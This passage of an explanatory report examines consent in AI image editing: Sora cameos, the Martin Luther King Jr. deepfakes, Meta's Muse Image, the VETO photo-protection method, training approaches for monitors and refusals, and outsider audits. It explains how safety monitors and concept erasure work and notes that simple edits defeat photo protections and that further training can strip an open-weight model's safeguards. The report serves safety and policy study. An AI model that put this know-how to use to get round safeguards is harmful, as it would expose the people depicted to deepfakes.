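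Willison is right about classifiers that examine one video at a time. A video of a pregnant woman in ordinary clothes is harmless in almost any other setting, and a filter that blocked it would also block a couple announcing a baby. But the writer worked out the purpose by looking at the account, where the pattern was obvious, and software could review accounts too. It would miss the first few videos and anyone whose taste was less consistent.

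She had chosen the most permissive setting, which let strangers put her in scenes, but she presumably expected jokes and had not necessarily agreed to this use. The influencer Jake Paul made a similar choice, and users responded with clips of him coming out as gay and giving make-up tutorials, Tangermann reported in *Jake Paul Invites Users to Fake Him on Sora*. Some people would call those clips harmless teasing and others mockery of gay men, but Paul's permission did not specify which scenes he would accept.

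OpenAI gave users more control over the scenes in which their cameos appeared. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) mentions preferences for how a cameo behaves, such as always wearing a fedora. Users could also write instructions to exclude, for instance, violent or political content. These instructions cover only scenes that the person thinks of beforehand, and few people would think to exclude scenes that show them pregnant.

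A later option, Strict mode, took a better approach. It limited major changes to the person's appearance, kept them out of embarrassing situations and kept traits such as gender presentation and religion broadly the same, without requiring them to predict what a stranger might want. If it worked as described, it should have stopped the pregnancy video, because a large belly is a major change of appearance. But users had to switch it on, and the tighter limits applied only to video makers they didn't follow. A woman who still followed her former partner would have had to remove his access separately.

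Withdrawing permission stopped new videos, and deleting existing ones removed them from Sora, but neither could remove copies already posted elsewhere. OpenAI reduced this risk by preventing downloads of drafts that contained a cameo and by watermarking published videos.

### Consent for Martin Luther King Jr.

Dead people can't record themselves, so Sora's main consent check could not apply to them. Within three weeks of the launch, realistic fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. had spread across social media. Some showed him saying racist things, stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police (Michigan Public, 2025). Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that his daughter Bernice King objected to people using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way.

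On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would stop making videos of him while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness, according to CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025). Other estates could ask for the same protection.

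OpenAI meant to block depictions of living people unless they enrolled, but it allowed depictions of dead people until a representative objected. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* stressed that OpenAI acted only after King's estate asked. MacRumors reported that the families of Robin Williams and the comedian George Carlin had also complained. A well-organised estate can watch a new app and contact the company within days, but most families can't, and many wouldn't know they had to object.

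An estate's wishes are only a substitute for the dead person's consent. Its owners may disagree with other relatives or have a financial interest in licensing the likeness. Their objections can stop a historian's video as well as a racist one. OpenAI's block applied to every video of King, so a teacher could no longer generate one to show her class a march that nobody had filmed.

A narrower rule against degrading videos would have been fairer to the teacher but harder to enforce. A video of a man taking food from a shop contains no nudity, gore or slur. It is racist because of who he is and which stereotype it repeats, and a filter would have to detect both. OpenAI could quickly block one very famous face, and that was probably the right first step, but it came too late for videos already in circulation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025)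 described one, posted beneath OpenAI's statement, that showed King swearing during a famous speech.

### Photos of family and friends

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that Sora users could make videos from photos of family and friends who had not enrolled. It required no evidence of consent beyond the user's attestation. To compensate, it applied stricter filters to these videos than to videos of enrolled users and put a watermark on every shared video.

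Adjusting the filters to the evidence of consent makes sense. A person enrolled in Sora would see any draft that included them and could delete it, but someone whose photo was uploaded by another user might never find out. OpenAI described no notification for people in uploaded photos, which would have been hard to provide because a photo doesn't come with its subject's contact details.

OpenAI didn't list what the stricter filters blocked, so it is unclear how much they helped. If they blocked nudity and violence but not embarrassing scenes, a man could still tick the consent box and animate a photo of his former partner to show them drunk on a park bench.

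The box may still have made some users reconsider uploading a stranger's photo, because they had to state that the stranger agreed. OpenAI could have tested this by showing the box to a random half of users and comparing how many in each half gave up. However, some of those who gave up would have been conscientious people who had a harmless photo of several friends and didn't want to contact each of them.

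OpenAI closed Sora about five weeks after the announcement, citing demand for computing power and a need to focus. The trial was too short to show that attestation worked, but given those reasons, the closure is not evidence that it failed.

### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Meta launched its image generator Muse Image on 7 July 2026. If a user named a public Instagram account in a prompt, Meta AI could use that account's public photos as a reference (TechRepublic, *Meta’s Muse Image Explained*). Meta included every adult with a public account by default and did not notify the people depicted.

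Critics of Meta's AI image feature complained that Meta had not asked for consent. The actor Hannah Einbinder objected that Meta had switched the feature on automatically. SAG-AFTRA called anything other than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta said the generator had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, Axios reported, but this did not address the complaint about consent.

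Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company wrote that it had meant to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". People did have that control if they found the setting. But in the three days before the withdrawal, Meta could not tell people who were happy to take part from people who didn't know they were taking part, because neither group had changed the setting.

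Users of the feature named the account they wanted to draw on, so Meta could check that account's setting without face recognition, avoiding a problem that makes opt-outs hard to enforce elsewhere. But it could not check the settings of everyone else in the photos. Sarah Whittle, a social media commentator quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*, asked about children's faces and about people who had never consented to appear on a public profile. An adult's account can contain many pictures of her toddler, for example. Even the clear opt-in that SAG-AFTRA wanted would have covered only the account holder, unless Meta had also checked whose face it was using.

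The withdrawal may have been incomplete. Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow News that a setting letting others "remix" a user's content was still on by default, and that Meta had not removed pictures made with the tagging feature. This is one consultant's account, and Meta did not respond to the outlet's questions. Meta also did not say how many of these pictures were made or how many accounts people had used, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers*.

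Muse Image still edits photos that users upload, and Meta's announcement describes no consent check for those photos. Someone who can no longer tag a colleague's account could still save a picture from it and upload that. Removing the tag made this slower, and many people who would tag a friend on a whim won't bother to save and upload a photo. It also took away Meta's apparent endorsement, which may have been the more important change.

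Meta reversed its decision within three days, which is some evidence that public anger can enforce consent when the law does not, but other pressures may have contributed. The Indian government was planning to examine whether the tool complied with its deepfake rules, and Fulks pointed out that Meta has a large presence in India. The critics also included a Hollywood union and a major talent agency. A private person whose photo is misused in an ordinary editor has no comparable influence.

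### Putting the objection in the photo

Enrolment, settings and lists each apply only at the company that runs them. A person who opts out at OpenAI is not protected at Google, let alone from somebody who runs an open-weight model at home. Some researchers have therefore tried to attach the person's objection to the photo itself.

*VETO*, a July 2026 paper from researchers at TU Darmstadt, mentions several designs for blocking photo edits. GuardDoor and VisiLock require the developer to train protection or an authorisation mechanism into the model. Mirage makes tiny changes to a photo so that a service's existing moderation wrongly flags it and refuses the edit. All three rely on safeguards in the editing model or service, which somebody running an unrestricted model can remove. A mark on a photo also can't prove who added it, so a politician's staff could mark her press photos to block satire.

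The VETO method needs no cooperation from the editing software's developer. Its aim is to change a photo so slightly that people barely notice, but in a way that stops an open-weight editor from reusing the person in it. To make a new image, such an editor repeatedly works out how much each part of the draft should draw on each part of the photo. These attention weights are large where the match matters, for example between the eyes in the draft and the eyes in the photo. VETO searches for pixel changes that spread the weights out. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that part i gives to part j, it maximises

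H = −Σ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ,

summed over the links from the draft to the photo and from the photo to the draft. H is larger when the editor draws a little on everything and smaller when it concentrates on a few details. A limit ε keeps the change small. With ε = 4, no colour value moves by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The owner doesn't have to guess what somebody will ask for, because the search uses an empty instruction.

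The test used 300 editing tasks, divided equally between general edits, defamation and graphic violence. Half of the tasks changed something within the original scene, and half moved the person or object into a new one. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged whether each edit had succeeded, and human raters checked the results.

On the editor FLUX.2, successful edits fell from 243 of the 300 (81%) to 10 (3%). Human raters put the rates at 89% and 4%. In the defamation tasks, which are closest to the bench picture, success fell from 75% to 2%, and was only 3% when the editor had five attempts. A second editor, FIBO-Edit, was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 58% to 10%, and the change to the photo was more visible.

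These numbers somewhat overstate the protection, because an edit also counted as a failure if visible flaws made it unconvincing, and a distorted picture of a recognisable woman can still humiliate her. The protection also doesn't distinguish between users. The success rate for general edits fell from 91% to 6%, so a friend who has permission to add a party hat would need the original file.

The main weakness is that the protection is fragile. The researchers changed the protected photos in ordinary ways before editing them, and compared the success rate with that of unprotected photos changed in the same way. In the table, 100% means the protection did nothing. The researchers designed the "hardened" versions to survive such changes.

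| What happened to the photo first | ε = 4 | ε = 8, hardened | ε = 16, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Slight crop | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resizing | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| Compression and resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| Software that removes such changes | 98% | 94% | 53% |
| Distortion of the photo (0 = none) | 0.054 | 0.190 | 0.420 |

The researchers compress and then resize photos to simulate what social networks do to uploads. That test suggests the version behind the 3.33% result could lose all its effect as soon as the photo's owner posts it. The strongest version survives much better but distorts the photo nearly eight times as much. People might accept that distortion in a picture they feel uneasy about sharing, but probably not in their wedding photos.

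VETO also has to be fitted to particular editors. When photos were protected against one version of FLUX.2, edits by four related versions succeeded at most 6% of the time, and a single change to a photo could protect it against both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. The researchers did not test VETO on the editors inside hosted services such as ChatGPT. Protecting one photo took about 70 seconds on a data-centre graphics card and 34 gigabytes of its memory, so most people would have to send their photos to a company for protection.

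Even a perfect version would protect only the copies of a photo that the owner had treated. If a woman treated every picture on her public profile, that would help against strangers who find her there, but not against the former partner, who took the snapshot himself and has the original on his phone.

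## How the behaviour can be trained

A consent signal or a written policy protects people only if the models behind an image service follow it. Developers mostly get models to do this through training, in which they show a model examples of good responses or score its own attempts, and adjust the model accordingly. Before training, someone has to define a good response to a particular photo and request.

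### A rule precise enough to train on

OpenAI wants its Model Spec to be specific enough that one reader can answer a realistic prompt and another can recognise the answer as clearly inside or outside the rules. "Respect the people in photos" would fail that standard. For the picture of an ex-partner drunk on a park bench, a usable entry might read:

- Rule: do not put a real private person into a realistic scene that would humiliate them.
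- Reason: viewers may believe the scene, and the person can't object before it spreads.
- Hard cases: a birthday card for a close friend, or a crop of a photo in which the person really was drunk.

Teaching a model the reason for the behaviour helps it handle cases that nobody listed. For example, it can work out that a picture of a neighbour falling off a giant snail is fairly harmless, because nobody would believe it was real.

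OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also illustrates its rules with short examples, which usually pair a compliant answer with a violating one. In one example, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The compliant answer declines but offers information about appealing an insurance decision, and a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation. By the same standard, a model that refuses to make the bench picture should offer to make a different card.

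Even a precise rule may not produce the intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, an image editing model that learns to refuse "put my colleague in a swimsuit" may have learned only to avoid the word "swimsuit".

### Crossing photos with requests

To prevent such shortcuts, a developer can pair the same photo with different requests and the same request with different photos. Suppose a strict rule forbids putting clothed people in swimwear or sharpening nude photos of real people, but allows covering a nude body.

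| Photo | "Sharpen the picture" | "Put her in a swimsuit" |
|---|---|---|
| Clothed woman | Allow | Refuse |
| Nude woman | Refuse | Allow |

A filter that scores the photo and the request separately, then adds the scores, can't classify all four photo-request pairs correctly. Suppose the photos score P₁ and P₂, the requests score R₁ and R₂, and the filter refuses any pair that totals T or more. Permitting the two acceptable pairs requires P₁ + R₁ < T and P₂ + R₂ < T, so the four scores must add up to less than 2T. Refusing the other two pairs requires P₁ + R₂ ≥ T and P₂ + R₁ ≥ T, so the same four scores must also add up to at least 2T, which is impossible. The model therefore has to learn the combinations, which requires examples of all four.

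Yang and colleagues crossed photos with instructions in this way to test editors, and developers could do the same to build training sets. Some pairs will make no sense, such as a request to remove a stranger from a photo of one person. For *VETO*, two researchers reviewed every pair and kept only those both approved. They discarded ambiguous instructions and, for edits that depended on identity, photos in which the person was hard to recognise.

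For harmful requests, developers should use synthetic photos, as the VETO researchers did, because collecting photos of real women to pair with requests to undress them would itself misuse their likeness. But synthetic portraits may lack the clutter of family snapshots. *Unsafe2Safe* (2026) describes a way to keep real scenes. One model finds privacy-sensitive images and writes two captions for each, one with the sensitive details and one without. A second model turns the safer caption into an editing instruction, and an image editor redraws the picture. Neither method produces images of recognisable politicians, so training on satire still requires some photos of real public figures.

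### Three places to train

The chat model is the only part of the system that can talk to the user. It can accept a request, decline it, suggest an alternative or ask a question. Asking "Should I remove the stranger or just blur him?" helps it choose the right edit. Asking "Does your friend agree?" is much less useful, because the user can say yes even if the friend hasn't agreed. OpenAI attributed the chat model's refusals of image requests in GPT-4o to post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned general knowledge.

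Developers can train the generator with a reward model, which scores edited pictures in place of a human judge. *EditReward* (2025) describes one trained to favour high-quality edits, and acknowledges that a better reward model could also help people make deepfakes. If the reward depends only on following the instruction and preserving the face, a convincing fake of somebody's ex-partner will score very well, so the developer has to add a separate score for harm to the person depicted.

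The third place to train the behaviour is the separate model that reviews inputs and outputs. It can compare the photo, the instruction and the finished picture, but it can usually only allow or block, so any acceptable alternative has to come from the chat model or the generator. It is easier to update, because a developer can retrain it without changing how the generator makes images.

### Teaching a monitor to apply the policy

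OpenAI calls its monitor a safety reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For the GPT-4o image system, OpenAI described using such a monitor only on finished images, with simpler classifiers for prompts and uploads. By Images 2.0, OpenAI was using this type of monitor on both inputs and outputs.

OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the monitor. Its best-known published method for teaching a model to reason about policies is deliberative alignment, which it developed for text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps:

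1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy text in front of a request, and record the model's reasoning and answer.
3. Discard the poor answers, using a second model that can read the policy.
4. Remove the policy text from the remaining examples and train the first model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it unprompted.
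5. Let the model answer more requests, and use the second model's scores to improve it further through reinforcement learning.

To train a photo monitor with deliberative alignment, the developer would add an image to each request. If a request includes a classmate's portrait and asks to swap her school uniform for a bikini, the model might reason that she looks under 18, that the edit would sexualise her and that the policy forbids this for any minor. In earlier methods, developers used the policy only to label answers, so the model had to infer the rule from the labels. Deliberative alignment also needs no human-written reasoning or answers, which makes it practical for tens of thousands of pairs of photos and requests.

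OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful text requests and at accepting harmless ones. But the second model both selects the examples and scores the later answers. If it misapplies the policy, for instance by treating every swimsuit as sexual, both steps will train the monitor to make that mistake. The quality of the original model matters too. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger teacher models gave fewer harmful responses on the training data, and traces unsafe behaviour to the base model.

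Other developers can try the method without access to OpenAI's internal policies. *STAR-1* (2025) presents an open version with eight policies, one for each category of risk. Each policy states an objective and rules for responding. Privacy is one of the categories, but a developer would still have to write the rules for editing photos.

### Safe completion

A model that can only comply or refuse handles borderline requests badly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving a version that stays within the policy, and declining with a reason and a constructive suggestion. In reinforcement learning, each response earns

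r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness to the user and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. Severe violations get a safety score of 0, and milder ones something in between.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completion. Human reviewers compared their answers to requests about illicit behaviour and judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less severe. In automated grading, however, it had slightly more violations on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

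These were all text requests, but OpenAI later trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 in the same way, which made violating images much rarer. Pictures raise a problem that text mostly doesn't, because a tamer picture of a woman still uses her face, whereas a vague answer about explosives contains less dangerous information than a detailed one. If she objects to appearing at all, no version that shows her is acceptable. The approach in *ALTSTEER* (2026) suits this case better, because it trains the model to refuse the same requests as before, but more constructively.

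### Scoring the swimsuit picture

Suppose a user uploads a photo of an adult friend in jeans at a barbecue and asks for a picture of her in a swimsuit. Nothing in the request suggests malice.

Under a harm-based rule that permits non-sexual swimwear, the ideal response is a picture of the friend in an ordinary swimsuit by a pool, with her pose and figure unchanged and a mark showing that AI made it. Under a consent-based rule, the service should decline to act on the user's word alone, briefly explain why and offer to make the picture once the friend approves it from her own account. That offer only works if the service has a system like Sora's cameos.

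The table gives invented scores for five responses. The helpfulness scores follow the four-point scale from Yuan and colleagues' evaluation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety, harm rule | Reward | Safety, consent rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decline, explain, offer to ask the friend | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Friend by the pool in her jeans | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
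| Friend in an ordinary swimsuit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend in a sexualised pose and swimsuit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm rule gives its highest score to the ordinary swimsuit picture, while the consent rule gives its highest score to offering to ask the woman. This difference depends heavily on the harm rule scoring the picture at 0.9. Most respondents in YouGov's American poll opposed letting AI tools show real adults in bikinis or underwear. A developer who took that opposition as evidence of harm might lower the score to 0.5. The model would then score higher under the harm rule by leaving her in her jeans or offering to ask her, so the two rules would largely agree.

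One weakness is that the formula gives zero reward to both a bare refusal and a sexualised picture, even though the picture could do lasting harm and the refusal is merely unhelpful. If the model never produced the better responses during training, it would not learn to favour the refusal over the picture. Subtracting a penalty for severe violations would fix this. The formula also counts the friend's interests only in the safety score, because the helpfulness score measures what the user gets.

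What the user says can change the answer under both rules. If the user adds that the friend would hate the picture, the model should decline. Under OpenAI's text policy, the model should likewise refuse someone who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if it would otherwise have given the information. Training examples should therefore include the same photo and swimsuit request with and without such a remark.

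### Penalising refusals and unequal treatment

The training data also needs plenty of permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones. If nine out of ten training requests should end in refusal, a model that refuses everything is right 90% of the time. Useful permitted examples include ordinary edits to photos of women in sportswear and the request "make this person heavier". OpenAI's model had refused the latter, which Jang regretted. Yang and colleagues' measure of over-refusal also counts refusals of requests that would reduce risk, such as blurring identifying details in an unsafe photo. A developer could use that measure as a penalty in training.

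The mix of examples should be the same for each group of people. If most requests about women in the training data are forbidden and most requests about men are harmless, the model may learn to treat a woman's face as a warning sign. Developers can reduce this risk with matched photos that differ mainly in the person's sex, age or skin tone, and a penalty such as

λ·O + μ·Σ(O₉ − O)², with 9 standing for the group,

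where O is the overall share of permitted requests that the model refuses and O₉ is the share for each group. Suppose it refuses 2% of permitted requests for one group and 6% for another of equal size. Refusing 6% for both would remove the second term but increase the first. Levelling down in this way doesn't pay as long as λ is more than 4% of μ. A similar penalty can cover missed violations, which matter more for sexualised edits.

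An image generator needs a separate reward for preserving faces, with results measured separately for each demographic group, because penalizing refusals won't stop it from lightening someone's skin when it edits a photo. Adding a description of the face to the prompt can also reduce such changes without training. To address unequal depictions in images generated from text, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to GPT-4o's post-training.

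### Why training can't supply consent

Training can improve a model's estimate of how often people in pictures like the friend's barbecue photo would agree to a swimsuit edit. But no number of examples will let the model determine whether the friend agreed, because consent isn't visible in a photo.

That estimate can still guide a policy. Let p be the chance that she agrees, B the benefit of a welcome picture and L the harm of an unwelcome one. Making the picture does more good than harm on average if

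p·B > (1 − p)·L.

If 90% of friends would agree to a picture of themselves, the service should make it when an unwelcome picture is five times as bad as a welcome one is good, but not when it is ten times as bad. Either decision applies to every friend, so the service will either make pictures of the 10% who would object or refuse to make pictures of the 90% who would agree.

The product therefore has to collect evidence of consent, as Sora did with its attestation, and pass it to the model. Training can then pair the same photo and request with different levels of evidence: none, a ticked box, or verified approval from the person depicted. The model can learn that a ticked box is enough to add a party hat to someone's photo but not to show them in a swimsuit.

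The verified signal has to reach the model through a channel that users can't write to. OpenAI tells its models that instructions inside uploaded files and images have no authority by default. By the same reasoning, a caption reading "she said yes" is only a claim, and so is a user's statement that "the woman in the photo is me." OpenAI's model declines to write political persuasion tailored to a user, even at his own request, because he could be pretending to be the person he wants to manipulate.

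### Removing the ability to draw something

Developers can try to make a generator unable to produce certain content, instead of teaching it when to refuse. One way is to filter the training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from Sora's training data, and it filtered explicit material and personal information from the data for Images 2.5. Filtering is unlikely to remove an ability completely, because a model may still combine what it learned from swimwear, medical diagrams and classical sculpture.

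The other way is concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 1,234 exposed body regions in a nudity test. A milder version of the method reduced this to 224 and a stronger one to 180. The stronger version also made ordinary pictures worse, with an FID of 29.64 instead of 27.33. (FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photos, so lower is better.)

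An 85% reduction in detected regions is less impressive than it sounds, because 330 of the original regions were armpits, which also show in ordinary swimsuit pictures. *VisualErase* (2026) also reports that NudeNet, a widely used detector, often flagged censored or non-explicit images, so the researchers used a different model to judge explicit nudity. They trained their own method on 109 matched clothed images that kept the person, pose and scene, which teaches the generator what to draw instead of nudity.

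*TEA* (2026) shows examples of removing explicit content from two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and of erasing ten celebrities from an older model. These tests mostly use pictures made from text, so the results probably carry over only partly to photo editing. Erasing nudity should still help, since the generator has to invent the body under the clothes, but erasing a celebrity helps much less because the uploaded photo supplies the face. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Editing on the Generative Manifold* that suppressed content can return over a series of edits, so testing single pictures isn't enough.

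Little is known about how removing a concept from a generator affects legitimate images. A generator that can't draw breasts may also fail to illustrate a cancer examination or restore a Renaissance painting, both of which OpenAI's exceptions for medical and artistic contexts could allow. *VisualErase* and similar studies check general image quality, but a search found none that measured the damage to medical or artistic images. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), for example, uses 200 captions from a collection of everyday photos. Such a test could completely miss that a generator can no longer draw anatomy.

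### Models without outside filters

For a hosted service, these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits, because a monitor can allow the medical drawing and block the sexualised edit. The case for erasure is much stronger for open-weight models, because people can run them without any outside filters. For example, the self-hosted Qwen editor in Yang and colleagues' test refused no requests.

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so its developer can't guarantee that it will keep refusing requests or that erased concepts will stay erased. Data filtering is presumably harder to reverse, since somebody would have to teach the model what it never learned. A sensible developer would filter the data, train the model to keep people clothed when editing photos, and test both measures before release, because the developer can't recall the copies afterwards. The developer could reserve medical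 and artistic nudity for a hosted version with monitoring.

Consent is even harder to handle in a downloaded model. A developer can train the model to require verified approval, but whoever runs it controls the software that would supply that approval.

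## How the behaviour can be audited

Developers mostly test their image generators with prompts they keep secret, so nobody else can repeat those tests. But an outsider can check much of the same behaviour with volunteers, a list of requests and an ordinary paid account.

### An audit an outsider could run

Suppose an auditor recruits 720 adults who each supply a snapshot and agree in writing to the edits planned for it. The auditor picks 40 people for each of 18 groups, defined by sex, three age bands and three bands of skin tone. Each photo goes to the service with 15 requests:

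- six harmless ones, such as brightening the picture or removing a stranger
- four borderline ones, such as a cruel caricature or an ordinary swimsuit
- five that the company's written rules forbid, such as a fake news photo of the person being arrested

Sending each request three times makes 32,400 requests. At an assumed price of 5 cents each, they would cost $1,620, probably less than paying the volunteers.

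The volunteers' consent doesn't invalidate the test, because the service has no way to detect it. Before testing the borderline requests, the auditor should write down the expected answer to each and quote the rule behind it. Where a company's rules conflict, as OpenAI's do on harmless fantasy pictures, the auditor can report how often the service refuses without counting either refusing or complying as a mistake.

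Each request should be repeated because generators start from random noise, and some services refuse a request and then carry out an identical one. Seo and colleagues ran each portrait edit once with a fixed starting point, which makes an experiment easier to reproduce but can't show whether a second attempt would have lightened the same person's skin. The auditor should also send the requests in random order, so that a filter update halfway through doesn't affect one group more than another.

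Each response then needs separate scores for refusal, violation and identity change. For refusal, the auditor records whether the service returned a picture, declined or failed for technical reasons. Yang and colleagues retried requests three times after temporary errors, which helps avoid counting a technical failure as a refusal. For violation, the auditor records whether a returned picture breaks a rule, and for identity change, how much the person has changed. The auditor also has to note whether the service made the requested edit, since an untouched photo would otherwise score perfectly.

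Combining these scores can reward the wrong behaviour. Lee and colleagues rated responses to harmful requests from 0 to 3, with 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless picture and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. On that scale, a service that offers a safe alternative gets a worse average than one that only refuses.

### How many trials it takes

To compare refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

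trials in each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the groups were really treated alike, chance would still produce a "significant" gap one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For refusal rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives about 680 trials per group.

A good service may produce no violations during the audit, so estimating its violation rate needs a different calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a violation, auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

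| What the auditor wants to show | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Refusal rates of 10% and 15% differ | about 680 per group |
| Refusal rates of 5% and 10% differ | about 430 per group |
| Refusal rates of 2% and 3% differ | about 3,800 per group |
| Violation rate is under 1%, none seen | about 300 |
| Violation rate is under 0.1%, none seen | about 3,000 |
| Violation rate is under 0.1%, one seen | about 4,700 |

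These figures assume independent trials, but requests that share a photo tend to succeed or fail together. If each photo gets m requests and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many trials. In the audit above, each band of skin tone has 240 people with six harmless requests each, or 1,440 requests if the three repeats count as one. With a correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to about 960 independent trials. That is enough to detect a difference between 10% and 15%, which takes about 910 trials at the stricter significance level needed to compare all three bands.

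The same correction shows why extra requests can't replace extra people. Seo and colleagues had 720 edited pictures for each racial group, made from only 12 portraits. If results from the same portrait have a correlation of 0.1, those 720 pictures give about as much information as 104 independent ones.

The wording of requests also limits what an auditor can conclude about violations. If the 720 photos are paired with only five forbidden requests, a filter that has learned to block one phrase will probably block it all 720 times. Finding no violations would then be weak evidence about other phrasings, even though 3,600 pairs might seem enough to support a claim that the violation rate is under 0.1%. The auditor would do better to write several hundred forbidden requests and spread them evenly across the groups.

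### Where the faces come from

Synthetic faces harm nobody's privacy, and an auditor can match them very closely. For example, an auditor can generate two portraits with the same clothes, pose and lighting that differ only in skin tone, which is almost impossible with photos of real people. Synthetic faces work well for testing whether a service reacts to a word in the prompt, or whether it will undress someone who looks real.

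AI-generated photos of invented people may not trigger rules about real people. An invented face matches nobody on an opt-out list, and the file may carry a machine-readable mark identifying it as AI-generated. A service that reads the mark could reasonably apply looser rules, so a harmful picture of an invented woman doesn't prove that the service would have made one of a real woman. Running a few hundred requests on both kinds of photo would show whether the difference matters.

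Scraped collections such as FairFace contain photos of real people and are easy to obtain. Seo and colleagues chose FairFace partly because its licence permits research on edited versions of its images. But a publisher's licence isn't consent from the person in the photo, which makes it an awkward basis for an audit about consent. The researchers also wanted sharp, frontal, evenly lit faces with neutral expressions, and one reviewer picked the best candidate for each group. Such photos make face changes easier to measure, but the results are less informative about how a generator would treat a dim snapshot from a party.

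Sony AI released its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 to address the consent problem. The project's leader says in *FHIBE* that developers previously had to choose between using questionable public datasets, with their privacy and copyright risks, and not testing for bias at all. Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that FHIBE has more than 10,000 images. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that they show almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, who learned about the potential risks before agreeing. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts images "collected with consent, fair pay, and dignity" with those scraped from the internet.

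*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that the collection also supports comparisons between cameras and environments, including lighting and distance. An auditor could use this to check whether a service refuses more photos of darker-skinned people because of their skin or because more of those photos are dark. The collection has roughly five images per person, so the auditor could also check whether refusals depend on a person's face or on a particular photo.

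FHIBE is the best of the three sources for harmless requests, but the groups become too small when an auditor divides its 2,000 people by age, sex and region at once. Consent to appear in a fairness benchmark also doesn't cover being shown drunk on a park bench. For borderline and forbidden requests, the auditor should recruit volunteers who have seen the list of requests.

An auditor can't use any of these sources to test rules about particular people. For public figures, the auditor could pair official portraits with requests for obvious satire and harmless edits. To test an opt-out list, volunteers could join it, wait for confirmation and then let the auditor upload their photos.

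### Legal and ethical limits

Nobody should test a generator by asking for sexual images of children, and an outsider who did could commit a serious crime. The British government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that creating or possessing such images is illegal even if AI made them. A good motive doesn't necessarily protect the tester. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers risked committing an offence even if they produced an illegal image inadvertently. A minister gave the House of Lords the same warning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

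Britain has since created the legal basis for an authorised-tester scheme. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The power also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Hanson (2025) announced this extension in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* while the bill was before Parliament. The regulations can set conditions for testers, charge them fees and make it a crime to break the conditions.

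Section 111 protects no one until Parliament has approved the regulations and the government has authorised particular testers. A search found no regulations, although it may have missed some from autumn 2026. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The section permits testing but doesn't require any developer to arrange it.

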